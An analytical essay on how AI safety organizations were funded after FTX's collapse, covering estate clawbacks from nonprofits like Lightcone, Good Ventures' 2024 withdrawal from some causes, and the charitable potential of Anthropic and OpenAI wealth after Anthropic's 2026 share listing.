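Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million. By Habryka's account, it gave up around half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. Tallinn and the parent organization of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advanced the money for the settlement. In return, Tallinn expected to pay only half of any grants that SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had held back $1.29 million, so SFF would have to recommend almost $2.6 million before Lightcone received full grants again.

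The same thing happened well outside AI safety. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University, where both of Bankman-Fried's parents had taught law, decided to return gifts that a lawsuit put at about $5.5 million. Stanford said the gifts were largely for pandemic work. ProPublica also reached an agreement with the estate in November 2023.

The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. By spring 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone, according to a court-appointed examiner whose report Open Philanthropy's counsel summarized (Molly, in *FTX Examiner Report*). The lawyers concluded that the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth, but many people with grants under $50,000 had already received letters.

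The estate expected to distribute up to $16.3 billion, according to CoinDesk (2024), and the $70 million in charity repayments was less than half of 1% of that. The money mattered far more to the nonprofits' survival than to the creditors as a group. That didn't give the charities a right to keep it, because FTX's customers had never agreed to fund AI research and many had lost access to their savings.

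### Reputation and other donors' fortunes

The damage to the movement's reputation is much harder to measure. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders have to rely on its account of the result.

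The charity also decided to break itself up, with each project becoming independent over one to two years. Being part of one charity had saved the projects trouble when they were new, but it meant that any claim over one project's grant was against the charity they all shared. Robinson hoped that separating them would make the network more resilient.

Habryka wrote in 2024 that the collapse had reduced traffic and activity at almost everything close to effective altruism, especially 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum, but he thought LessWrong suffered much less. AI safety overlaps with effective altruism but has its own subject and audience, which probably protected it somewhat. Biologists who took Templeton's money could at least argue about whether it had influenced their research, but AI safety groups funded by FTX could not use their research to answer concerns about their donor's fraud conviction.

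Moskovitz's fortune came largely from Facebook, now Meta, and Tallinn kept much of his in cryptocurrency. Meta's shares and ether each lost roughly two-thirds of their value in 2022, but both men's giving held up. Open Philanthropy planned to give $700 million across all causes in 2023, up from $650 million in 2022, and SFF's total for 2022 was only slightly below the previous year's. Very rich donors who normally give away only a small fraction of their wealth can keep giving steadily through a bad year.

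### Who replaced the money

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and didn't depend on FTX's foundation. Soon after the collapse, Holden Karnofsky condemned the alleged fraud and announced that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its standard for grants meant to improve the long-term future, according to a summary at Longterm Wiki. Much less money was available for these projects, so some that would have won a grant before the collapse no longer would.

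Within weeks, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants for work on AI risk, biosecurity or community building, and from groups that had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside for creditors. Applicants had only to fill out a short form and submit their old proposal. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner if someone needed a faster decision. It promised to give some weight to stability but otherwise judged applicants by its new, higher standard, and it warned that it might reject a sizable fraction of them.

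One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could guarantee to cover any clawbacks. If few grantees ever had to repay, this would have been an efficient form of help, because each could then spend the money it was holding in reserve. Open Philanthropy didn't expect to offer this. A commenter objected that insurance makes a defendant more attractive to sue. An estate might not pursue a penniless researcher unless Moskovitz's money would cover the repayment.

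Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists a $1.25 million grant to ARC in November 2022, nearly five times its previous grant and the same amount FTX had given. The match may be a coincidence, but the grant left ARC about where it would have been if FTX had survived. The Center for AI Safety received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023, less than the $6.5 million in FTX payments that the estate was investigating. Redwood lost its FTX grant, and Open Philanthropy then halved its support for Redwood in 2023.

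Lightcone survived 2023 partly because two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, gave it $1 million each and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Its budget still fell from $8 million a year to $3 million, though some of the earlier spending may have been for the renovation.

### The shortage of 2023

Individuals and small projects had fewer options. The Future Fund had given them hundreds of grants in a few months, and their natural alternative was the Long-Term Future Fund, whose typical AI grant was about $25,000. In September 2023 Linchuan Zhang, one of its managers, wrote that the fund was about $450,000 a month short for the next six months. The fund gave out $6.67 million in 2023, an average of about $556,000 a month.

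FTX was only part of the cause. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund had decided to become more independent of each other, so Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the fund directly and instead offered to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. This was a sensible response to concentration, but in the short run it took away money that the fund's applicants needed.

New grantmakers also appeared. Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran partly with Tallinn's money, received about 600 applications for a first round of about $5 million. The Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to many funders at once, received about 500. Many of these proposals may have been weak, but by July 2023 alignment grantmakers were telling the researcher John Wentworth that they had more good projects than money, after years of telling him the opposite.

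Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, still had enough money but too few people to read proposals. Applicants could also find that other funders had too little money. More donors would have helped with the shortage of money, but reviewing proposals also required experienced grantmakers, and the Future Fund's entire team had just resigned.

### Did the collapse prove the movement fragile?

If the movement's resource base was fragile, total funding should have fallen and stayed down after FTX failed, and organizations should have closed. The table gives rough totals for the three largest funders.

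| Year | Open Philanthropy | SFF, AI only | Future Fund | Total, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 82 | about 10 | – | about 92 |
| 2022 | at most 43 | about 9 | 32 | at most 84 |
| 2023 | 46 | 30 | – | 76 |
| 2024 | 64 | 13 | – | 77 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and the earlier Open Philanthropy figures from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Subtracting the Georgetown grant from the *Genealogy*'s combined four-year total leaves at most $43 million for 2022. SFF's figures for 2021 and 2022 assume that about half of its money went to AI, as it did over its first four years. The Future Fund's $32 million includes grants that it may never have paid or that recipients later returned.

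On these numbers, funding fell by no more than about 10% in 2023 and then held steady. The 2021 total is misleadingly high because it includes about $39 million to renew the Georgetown center's funding for several years. Without that grant, the three funders gave about $53 million in 2021, well below their total for either year after the collapse. In July 2023 Stephen McAleese, who wrote the *Overview*, had expected the main effective altruist funders to give about 30% less than in 2022.

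Tallinn replaced much of the lost money through SFF, whose AI grants rose by about $21 million in 2023, roughly two-thirds of what the Future Fund had given. SFF's AI grants fell by about $17 million the next year, while Open Philanthropy's rose by about $18 million. Total funding barely changed, but only because one of the two donors gave more each time it would otherwise have fallen. They don't seem to have arranged this, and neither was bound to do it.

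The record of closures also suggests that the field recovered. ARC, the Center for AI Safety, Redwood and Lightcone all survived. The best-known closure of the period was the Future of Humanity Institute, whose decline Habryka attributes to Oxford's hiring freeze and ban on fundraising. The number of full-time researchers also rose from about 400 in 2022 to 650 in 2023, by the rough count in EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*.

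Large organizations are the easiest to count, however. Lists of closures don't include students who took software jobs because their summer grants never arrived, or nonprofits that people had planned to start in 2023 but never did. Many of the Future Fund's grants had gone to people like these, and the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage suggests that they had the most trouble finding another donor.

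Total funding returned to roughly its earlier level, but people had expected the Future Fund to add several hundred million dollars a year. The movement lost most of the money it had been counting on and had not replaced it by the end of 2024.

ChatGPT makes the aftermath of the collapse harder to interpret, because some of the money that followed might never have appeared without it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and over the next year AI risk became a mainstream political subject. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. That October a group of leading AI companies announced a $10 million safety fund, and in December OpenAI announced $10 million in research grants. Of the $111 million that the *Overview* counts for 2024, about $23 million came from OpenAI's grants, the companies' fund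 and a program at the US National Science Foundation.

LessWrong's traffic peaked in 2023, which Habryka credits largely to ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's widely read warnings. Tallinn's extra giving could have the same causes, since he was already worried about AI and had new reasons for urgency. But ether also recovered much of its value that year, so he could better afford to give.

We can partly check whether ChatGPT helped AI safety funding recover by looking at causes that lost FTX's support but gained nothing from ChatGPT. *Historical EA funding data* finds that grantmaking across effective altruism has declined steadily since 2022, while AI has taken a larger share, apparently at the expense of global health. AI safety therefore recovered better than the other causes, as one would expect if ChatGPT helped. But Open Philanthropy supports all these causes and can move money among them, so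 part of AI safety's recovery may be money moved from the others.

The collapse seems to have shown that many grantees were fragile, but that the field as a whole could survive losing one large donor when two others could give more and public interest was rising fast. It was a fairly gentle test, because the Future Fund lasted less than nine months and few organizations had time to build a permanent staff around its grants. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had been funding some groups for years, and in 2024 it supplied more than half of the field's grant money, which no other donor could have replaced in a year.

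## Good Ventures in 2024: a solvent donor narrows its giving

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped paying for several kinds of work, and some groups lost a major funder. This happened although Moskovitz and Tuna were still very rich and Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was growing.

Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one program. It also had no near-term plans to enter new causes. If it was giving about $700 million a year, the amount Open Philanthropy had planned for 2023, the cuts came to less than $35 million. Good Ventures said it had expanded so fast that its leaders no longer had time to engage properly with everything it funded. It took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and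 said the cuts were not a judgment of the work's value.

### What Good Ventures dropped

The announcement didn't list the areas. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave the example of research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. A reader who knew the animal programs also named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, reported that Good Ventures would no longer fund "rationality community building".

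Good Ventures relaxed some of these limits in October 2025, becoming willing to fund work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy groups and research on the long-run future. The limits on conservative policy groups had probably made the field less varied, though critics who call AI safety a near-monoculture might have welcomed less money for rationalists.

Good Ventures told the directly affected grantees before its public announcement, but it didn't publish a timetable. Berger apologized to these grantees for the unwelcome surprise. One commenter argued that a funder should leave a small area slowly because everyone affected starts looking for the same few openings at once. The commenter said American employers must give more notice of a mass layoff for the same reason.

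Rethink Priorities, a research organization that Good Ventures had supported heavily for the previous 18 months, lost funding for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. According to a reply in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding*, another foundation, The Navigation Fund, promised to support its insect research through 2026, but its other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. The writer thought it had probably also lost funding for research on digital minds because of the change.

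### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions in the comments under Berger's post. He later deleted his account, so his replies now appear as anonymous.

He explained that, besides money, grants took up his time and political influence, caused him worry, and required energy to defend. He would accept all this for work he believed in. Insect welfare needed little money, but after thinking about it for a long time he still wasn't convinced that it deserved attention he could give to chickens, cows or pigs.

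One of his concerns was reputation. He feared that grants for digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He still hoped another donor would fund the research. He also didn't want to find out that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed, and he thought the rationalists' norms of debate allowed fringe views in, even at events run by other people.

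Moskovitz objected when readers reduced his reasons for narrowing the giving to public relations. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* likewise thought Moskovitz's objections to the rationalists were mainly moral, but admitted knowing little of the background.

Moskovitz had first tried to screen individual grants, but he couldn't tell from a proposal which ones he would later regret. He also no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to rely on it. Excluding a whole category takes much less of a donor's time, but it rules out grants the donor would have liked.

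Some readers suggested that Moskovitz endow an independent organization and let it choose the grants. He had once proposed this himself, but his staff had persuaded him that critics would still blame him for whatever it funded. He cited a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city still saw him as a supporter. An endowment would make grantees more independent of a donor but might not protect the donor's reputation.

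### Lightcone's search for other donors

Open Philanthropy had already started to withdraw from Lightcone in 2023. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* lists a recommended $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Good Ventures then ruled out further support, so Lightcone could not renew a grant worth about $1.3 million a year when its whole budget was around $3 million.

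In late 2024 Lightcone asked the public for $3 million to cover the next twelve months. It had about $200,000 in the bank. It needed more than usual because it had postponed a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven, its Berkeley campus, and now owed two payments in one year. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, estimated that the first million would keep it open until May 2025, the second until November and the third until the end of the year.

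*(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* roughly estimates Lightcone's losses by treating its three big funders as equal. FTX and Open Philanthropy no longer funded it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) remained, but half of its grants would go toward repaying the advance for the FTX settlement, which left Lightcone with about a sixth of its earlier support. SFF could not easily make up the difference, because about half of its recommenders typically had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, often due to friendships with its staff.

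The appeal raised just over $2 million. One donor gave $150,000, and Lightcone named a garden after him. Many LessWrong users gave between $1,000 and $25,000. In mid-2025 SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a pooled fund for effective altruist projects, contributed enough for Lightcone to make the late interest payment without taking out a loan.

Lighthaven also earned more than Habryka had expected. It brought in about $3.2 million in 2025 and cost $3.6 million, including that year's interest. Lightcone therefore needed $0.4 million in donations for the campus, $1.7 million for LessWrong and its other projects, and $1 million for the postponed payment. These needs totaled $3.1 million, and Lightcone received almost exactly that amount.

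Some of Good Ventures' money probably still reached Lightcone as rent from MATS, the training program that Open Philanthropy supports. MATS accounted for about $1.2 million of Lighthaven's revenue in 2025, though it was about to move to its own building.

Lightcone had to raise money again for 2026. It sought $2 million, and Habryka expected to close the organization and sell the campus if it couldn't raise $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155 raised, just above that minimum. Hundreds of small donors are unlikely to leave all at once, but Lightcone has to persuade them again every year.

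A 2020 survey gives some evidence about whether Open Philanthropy would have kept funding Lightcone if the choice had been its own. Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people doing work it considered promising what had influenced them, then estimated how much each organization had spent per unit of influence. The estimate was $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, including the EA Forum. These figures favor LessWrong, but they are averages, and the survey was poor at detecting harm because it only reached people who had ended up in the field.

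Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, thought LessWrong had been very valuable. He suspected that the benefit of each extra dollar falls faster there than at many other grantees, since users write most of the content. Even so, he thought people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best donation options. Good Ventures withdrew before Open Philanthropy reached a decision, and he didn't know what that decision would have been.

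### Guessing what the donor wants

Habryka also argues that the withdrawal affected groups that kept their grants. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, he claims that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He says Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project now had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, not just safe in fact.

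If staff have to guess what a donor will accept, grantees do too. According to Habryka, an organization could lose all its Good Ventures money for doing almost any rationality community building, even as a small part of its work. He says nobody was sure exactly what counted, which makes minor activities very risky.

Suppose a group receives $1 million a year from one donor and wants to hold a conference that it values at $50,000. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the conference would offend the donor and end the grant. The expected loss is $100,000, so the group cancels, although the donor probably wouldn't have minded. If the donor gave $200,000, the expected loss would be $20,000 and the conference would go ahead. A clear list of banned activities would also help, because the group could stop worrying about anything not on it.

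Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that his decisions were having a chilling effect, but wrote that it "wasn't what I was aiming for". He said he chose to explain less because effective altruists found more to argue with whenever he gave more detail. As a result, grantees had to guess more about his decisions.

Habryka had lost a large grant and had said that he considered Open Philanthropy's grantmaking harmful overall, so he is not a neutral witness. Open Philanthropy sent the podcast a written response but didn't provide anyone to interview. Habryka's argument is still plausible, because people who depend on a single source of money have good reason to be careful. But nobody has counted the canceled projects, and people rarely disclose that they are censoring themselves.

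### PauseAI US and the charge of favoring Anthropic

Holly Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and accuses it of really refusing "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* repeats the accusation and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

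The suspicion is understandable, because a family tie to Anthropic gives Open Philanthropy a possible motive, but the tie doesn't establish why the staff said no. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. A pause would stop much of what Anthropic does. A funder could also think that a pause was unachievable, or that a new group led by a first-time fundraiser was a poor bet. Open Philanthropy's doubts about strict regulation go back to at least 2020, before Anthropic was founded.

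Elmore also describes people in AI safety who were afraid to do things AI companies disliked, because the companies might stop cooperating with them. Fear of losing access to the companies could make people cautious in the same way as fear of losing a grant.

PauseAI US found other funders. Elmore reports in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that individual gifts of about $400 to $10,000 let her leave her previous job, and that she also received a Lightspeed grant. PauseAI US later raised $100,000 from the public, more than a third of what it needed for 2025. Elmore says the Future of Life Institute and SFF have also supported it, and she thinks it is probably more secure than charities funded entirely by Open Philanthropy.

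### The funders' side

Moskovitz wrote that he wanted "agency over our grants". This is a strong argument against the idea that past support entitles a group to more. Donors don't have to fund projects they object to, and Good Ventures explained its reasons more openly than many foundations would.

Moskovitz also hoped that other donors would take over the areas he left. Berger called the movement's heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk" and invited philanthropists to get in touch. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Good Ventures was approaching the rate of giving its founders needed to spend their fortune in their lifetimes, and Open Philanthropy had begun working with other donors on a large scale.

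Other donors have preferences too. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka calls even SFF "risk averse and opinionated". A group rejected by one funder has a better chance if other funders have different preferences, but it still has to suit one of them.

Open Philanthropy's team for catastrophic risks also said that, like most funders, it turns down the great majority of opportunities, and that outsiders can't infer its reasons from a refusal alone. This applies to PauseAI US, but less to Lightcone, because Good Ventures had excluded Lightcone's kind of work altogether.

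### How this differed from a bankruptcy

FTX's collapse harmed its grantees regardless of what they worked on, and the estate could demand back money they had already spent. Good Ventures left past grants alone and continued to fund most of the field. The three largest funders gave about as much to AI safety in 2024 as in 2023, so a chart of total spending would not reveal a problem.

When a respected donor drops a group but keeps funding similar groups, other donors may suspect that something is wrong with the one it dropped. In this respect, a selective cut can be harder to recover from than a donor's collapse. After FTX failed, it was clear that its grantees' losses had nothing to do with their work, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for funding. Good Ventures tried to prevent suspicion by saying that its cuts didn't reflect on the groups' work, but it couldn't control how other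 donors interpreted them.

A grantee could have watched cryptocurrency prices for warning signs in 2022, but could not have learned from Moskovitz's finances that his views were changing. A reserve of a few months' expenses helps whether a donor goes bankrupt or changes his mind. A second donor with the same priorities protects a group if the first goes bankrupt, but not if both change their minds.

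The groups that lost money had also grown partly through the donor's support. Open Philanthropy had funded LessWrong for years, and Habryka says its staff discouraged him from building SFF and Lightspeed, which might have brought in other donors. One reader objected that Tallinn was already willing to fund both, so money from Open Philanthropy would have made them less independent. Habryka answered that he had wanted help with running costs so that more donors could use the system. Moskovitz regretted any discouragement. He wrote that FTX's arrival had made him feel the movement was finally getting several large funders, and that he became preoccupied with the lack of them again when FTX collapsed.

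### Telling steering from selection

A donor can change which groups grow just by choosing which ones to fund, but Habryka alleges that Good Ventures also changed what groups do. Lists of grants can't settle this, because a group that dropped a sensitive project looks the same in them as a group that never wanted one.

Researchers could test Habryka's argument by comparing groups that got most of their money from Good Ventures with similar groups that got little or none. The argument would be much stronger if only the dependent groups cut back on sensitive events and publications after 2024. If both cut back equally, a change in opinion across the field would be a better explanation. The most informative cases would be projects that somebody else was willing to pay for, since a group that abandons one of those is probably protecting its other grants.

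The partial reversal in October 2025 offers another test. Existing grantees speaking publicly about digital minds for the first time, without asking for money to do so, would be more revealing than new proposals on the subject. New proposals would prove little, because researchers apply for whatever money is available.

The best evidence of why Open Philanthropy refused to fund PauseAI US would be its internal assessment of the group from 2023, alongside its assessments of other new advocacy groups. If staff rated PauseAI US above groups they later funded, lack of merit would be a poor explanation for the refusal. Elmore's accusation would also need evidence such as records showing that staff considered the effect on Anthropic, or a pattern of rejecting well-rated groups whose demands threatened the company.

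## Anthropic and OpenAI wealth: the next patrons

By late 2026, the donors most likely to take over the areas Moskovitz had left were people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

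Until then, most of the staff's wealth had been in shares with no public market. In February, Anthropic had let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, but a stock market listing gives every share a public price and lets owners sell or donate their shares after a waiting period.

### Three channels of giving

Anthropic's money can reach charities through a company-owned fund, employee stock pledges that the company matches, and the seven co-founders' personal pledges. All three consist of Anthropic shares, so their value changes every trading day. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23. On December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, at roughly $120, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

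| Channel | Shares, in millions | Billions of dollars at $83 | At $87.64 | At $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70 | 74 | 102 |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 | 20 | 21 | 29 |
| Company's match | about 560 | 46 | 49 | 67 |
| Co-founders' pledge | about 1,350 | 112 | 118 | 162 |
| Total | about 3,000 | 249 | 263 | 360 |

The fund's share count comes from Anthropic's stock market filing. The two employee rows are based on estimates by the news site TechCrunch, which Canelakes converts to other share prices. The founders' row is 80% of their 1.69 billion shares, a count given in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

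About three billion shares are involved, so each $1 change in the share price changes their total value by about $3 billion. That is about three times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Anthropic has already transferred the Public Benefit Fund's shares, which made up 5% of the company in June. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the board could next add shares at $124.50, less than 4% above the price on December 4. At that price, 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion.

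But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. According to *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic chose this form over an ordinary charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. A private foundation in the United States must pay out at least 5% of its assets a year, which on $102 billion would be about $5 billion. Anthropic's fund has no such minimum, and the company hasn't announced when it will start giving.

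About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its program for donating shares to charity. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, charities get 4,000, worth $480,000 at the latest price. TechCrunch's estimates imply that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-to-one match.

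Other shareholders bear part of the cost because the match reduces their share of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, because the offering's terms lock up the shares for up to 180 days. After that, much of the stock will probably go into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts where donors make irrevocable gifts, take the tax deduction immediately, and choose the recipients later.

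The law sets no deadline for choosing recipients. In *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, Allardice and Goldberg (2026) write that American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out only about a quarter of it a year, some of which goes to other donor-advised funds. Allardice runs the charity GiveDirectly and Goldberg runs Founders Pledge, which advises donors, so both have an interest in faster giving. Adam Nash expects this younger generation to give faster, though he too has an interest, as head of a company that provides such accounts to Anthropic's staff.

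Anthropic's founders have pledged the largest sum, but their pledge has the weakest legal force. Anthropic's filing calls their promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They also face the longest lockup, up to 365 days, though they can sell or give away a portion after about 180.

The record of similar promises is mixed. Allardice and Goldberg find that follow-through on the Giving Pledge, which many billionaires have signed since 2010, has been underwhelming. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's founders to keep their word eventually and questioned the idea of leaving a child $14 billion.

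Anthropic's founders could give away far more than 80% of their stock without losing their say in the company, so one common reason for founders to hold on to stock doesn't apply to them. Together they have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and each can help control that vote while keeping only 2% of their original ordinary shares. They don't control the whole board, however, because a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

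### How much is meant for AI safety

None of the three channels reserves anything for AI safety. Anthropic says it keeps its safety research in-house because the research also has commercial value, and its example for the Public Benefit Fund is help for workers displaced by AI. Dario Amodei presented the founders' pledge in January 2026 as a response to the concentration of wealth.

The company's smaller commitments follow the same pattern. It has promised $200 million for research and other work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy program. In 2026 it also gave $40 million, about 9% of the $440 million total, to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That money was for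 politics rather than research.

Employees can choose differently, and some surely will. Nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI laboratories combined. But they are a tiny fraction of the staff, and effective altruists also care about malaria and farm animals. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that charities for the global poor and for wild animals were also preparing for this money.

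Even a small share would be large for this field. If 1% of the $360 billion went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $360 million a year, slightly more than Open Philanthropy committed in 2025. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, 1% of which is almost the same amount. Nobody knows whether 1% is too high or too low, and that depends mostly on choices a few thousand people haven't yet had to make.

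### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made a more explicit commitment. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would begin with $25 billion for health research and technical work on "AI resilience", which it compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. The announcement included no deadline and no split between the two areas.

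If resilience got only a tenth of the $25 billion, it would receive $2.5 billion, about seven times Open Philanthropy's AI safety commitments in 2025. But much of that might go to projects that people in the movement would call security or public health. For example, a program to harden hospitals against AI-assisted hacking would count as resilience but wouldn't employ anyone to work on alignment.

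The foundation's wealth is also hard to turn into cash. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, worth roughly $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026), a regional news digest. OpenAI is not publicly traded, and its business has weakened since that valuation. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that sales barely grew in the two months through November and that the company had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. The foundation could still make large grants if its stake lost half its value, but it might have to sell shares when few investors wanted them.

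### Who will advise the new donors

Engineers who have just become rich and still work long hours have little time to assess grants. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a center on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, called this an "ignorance gap". Several organizations offer to help. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its multi-donor funds, and Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project provide similar services for AI safety.

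Longview has grown quickly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter article from 2026, credits it with directing $198 million toward reducing AI risk. If that is right, almost a third of the total came in 2025, when Longview directed more than $60 million. But the article isn't a reliable source for totals. It says Coefficient Giving has distributed about $336 million in all, while the Associated Press puts the figure at more than $8 billion.

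Advisers face the same staff shortage that limited Open Philanthropy. The article cites a review that found only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them junior, and a job posting in which Coefficient Giving expected one new employee to direct more than $30 million in the first year. A very small number of people could therefore direct money from thousands of Anthropic employees. The founder of Coordinal Research, a safety project that Coefficient Giving turned down for $1 million in funding, said in May 2026 that the field had "effectively one big funder".

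Berger said in July that he didn't expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Whether he is right depends partly on how many of the new donors decide for themselves where to give.

### Old donors with new shares

Some of the movement's existing donors also own part of Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor. A spokesperson told The New York Times that in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit they haven't named so that they wouldn't profit personally.

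Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a news story published before the listing, named him among the investors who stood to gain.

FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic. In 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold the stake, then about 8% of the company, in two sales that brought in about $1.3 billion for FTX's creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the price as $884 million, which covers only the first sale. The estate also spent years asking nonprofits to return their grants. If Bankman-Fried had run an honest company and kept the shares, the Future Fund could have become the richest funder in the field. Later funding rounds would have diluted the stake, but even 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion at the offer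 price.

When a field's donors own the same stock, a fall in its price can cut all their giving at once. Suppose a field has three donors, who each give a fixed fraction of their wealth every year, currently $100 million each. Anthropic shares make up 20% of Ana's fortune, 60% of Ben's and all of Chloe's. If the shares lose two-thirds of their value, as Meta's did in 2022, Ana's giving falls to $87 million, Ben's to $60 million and Chloe's to $33 million. The field loses 40% of its money. If only Chloe had owned the stock, the field would have lost 22%.

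How well this describes the real donors depends on how much Anthropic stock they have kept. Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook, is probably closer to Ana than to Chloe. His wealth was around $10 billion in early 2026, according to Transformer. Moving shares to a nonprofit ends the couple's personal profit from them but doesn't reduce the movement's exposure to Anthropic, because the nonprofit's budget still rises and falls with the company's value until it sells the shares.

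Meta has also invested heavily in AI, so a general loss of confidence in the technology would hurt Moskovitz's older wealth. The stocks don't always move together in the short run. On November 23 the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic fell 1.4%, though a single day is weak evidence about what would happen in a crash.

There is a reasonable argument for tying safety money to AI stocks. If AI advances quickly, the shares should be worth a lot just when safety research is most urgent, and if progress stalls, the field can manage with less. This works only when the share price rises and falls with the danger. Anthropic's shares could collapse because a competitor with weaker safeguards had overtaken it, which would leave the movement poorer at a particularly bad time. Donors could avoid much of this risk by selling as soon as the lockups end and diversifying.

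### Paying the people who judge the company

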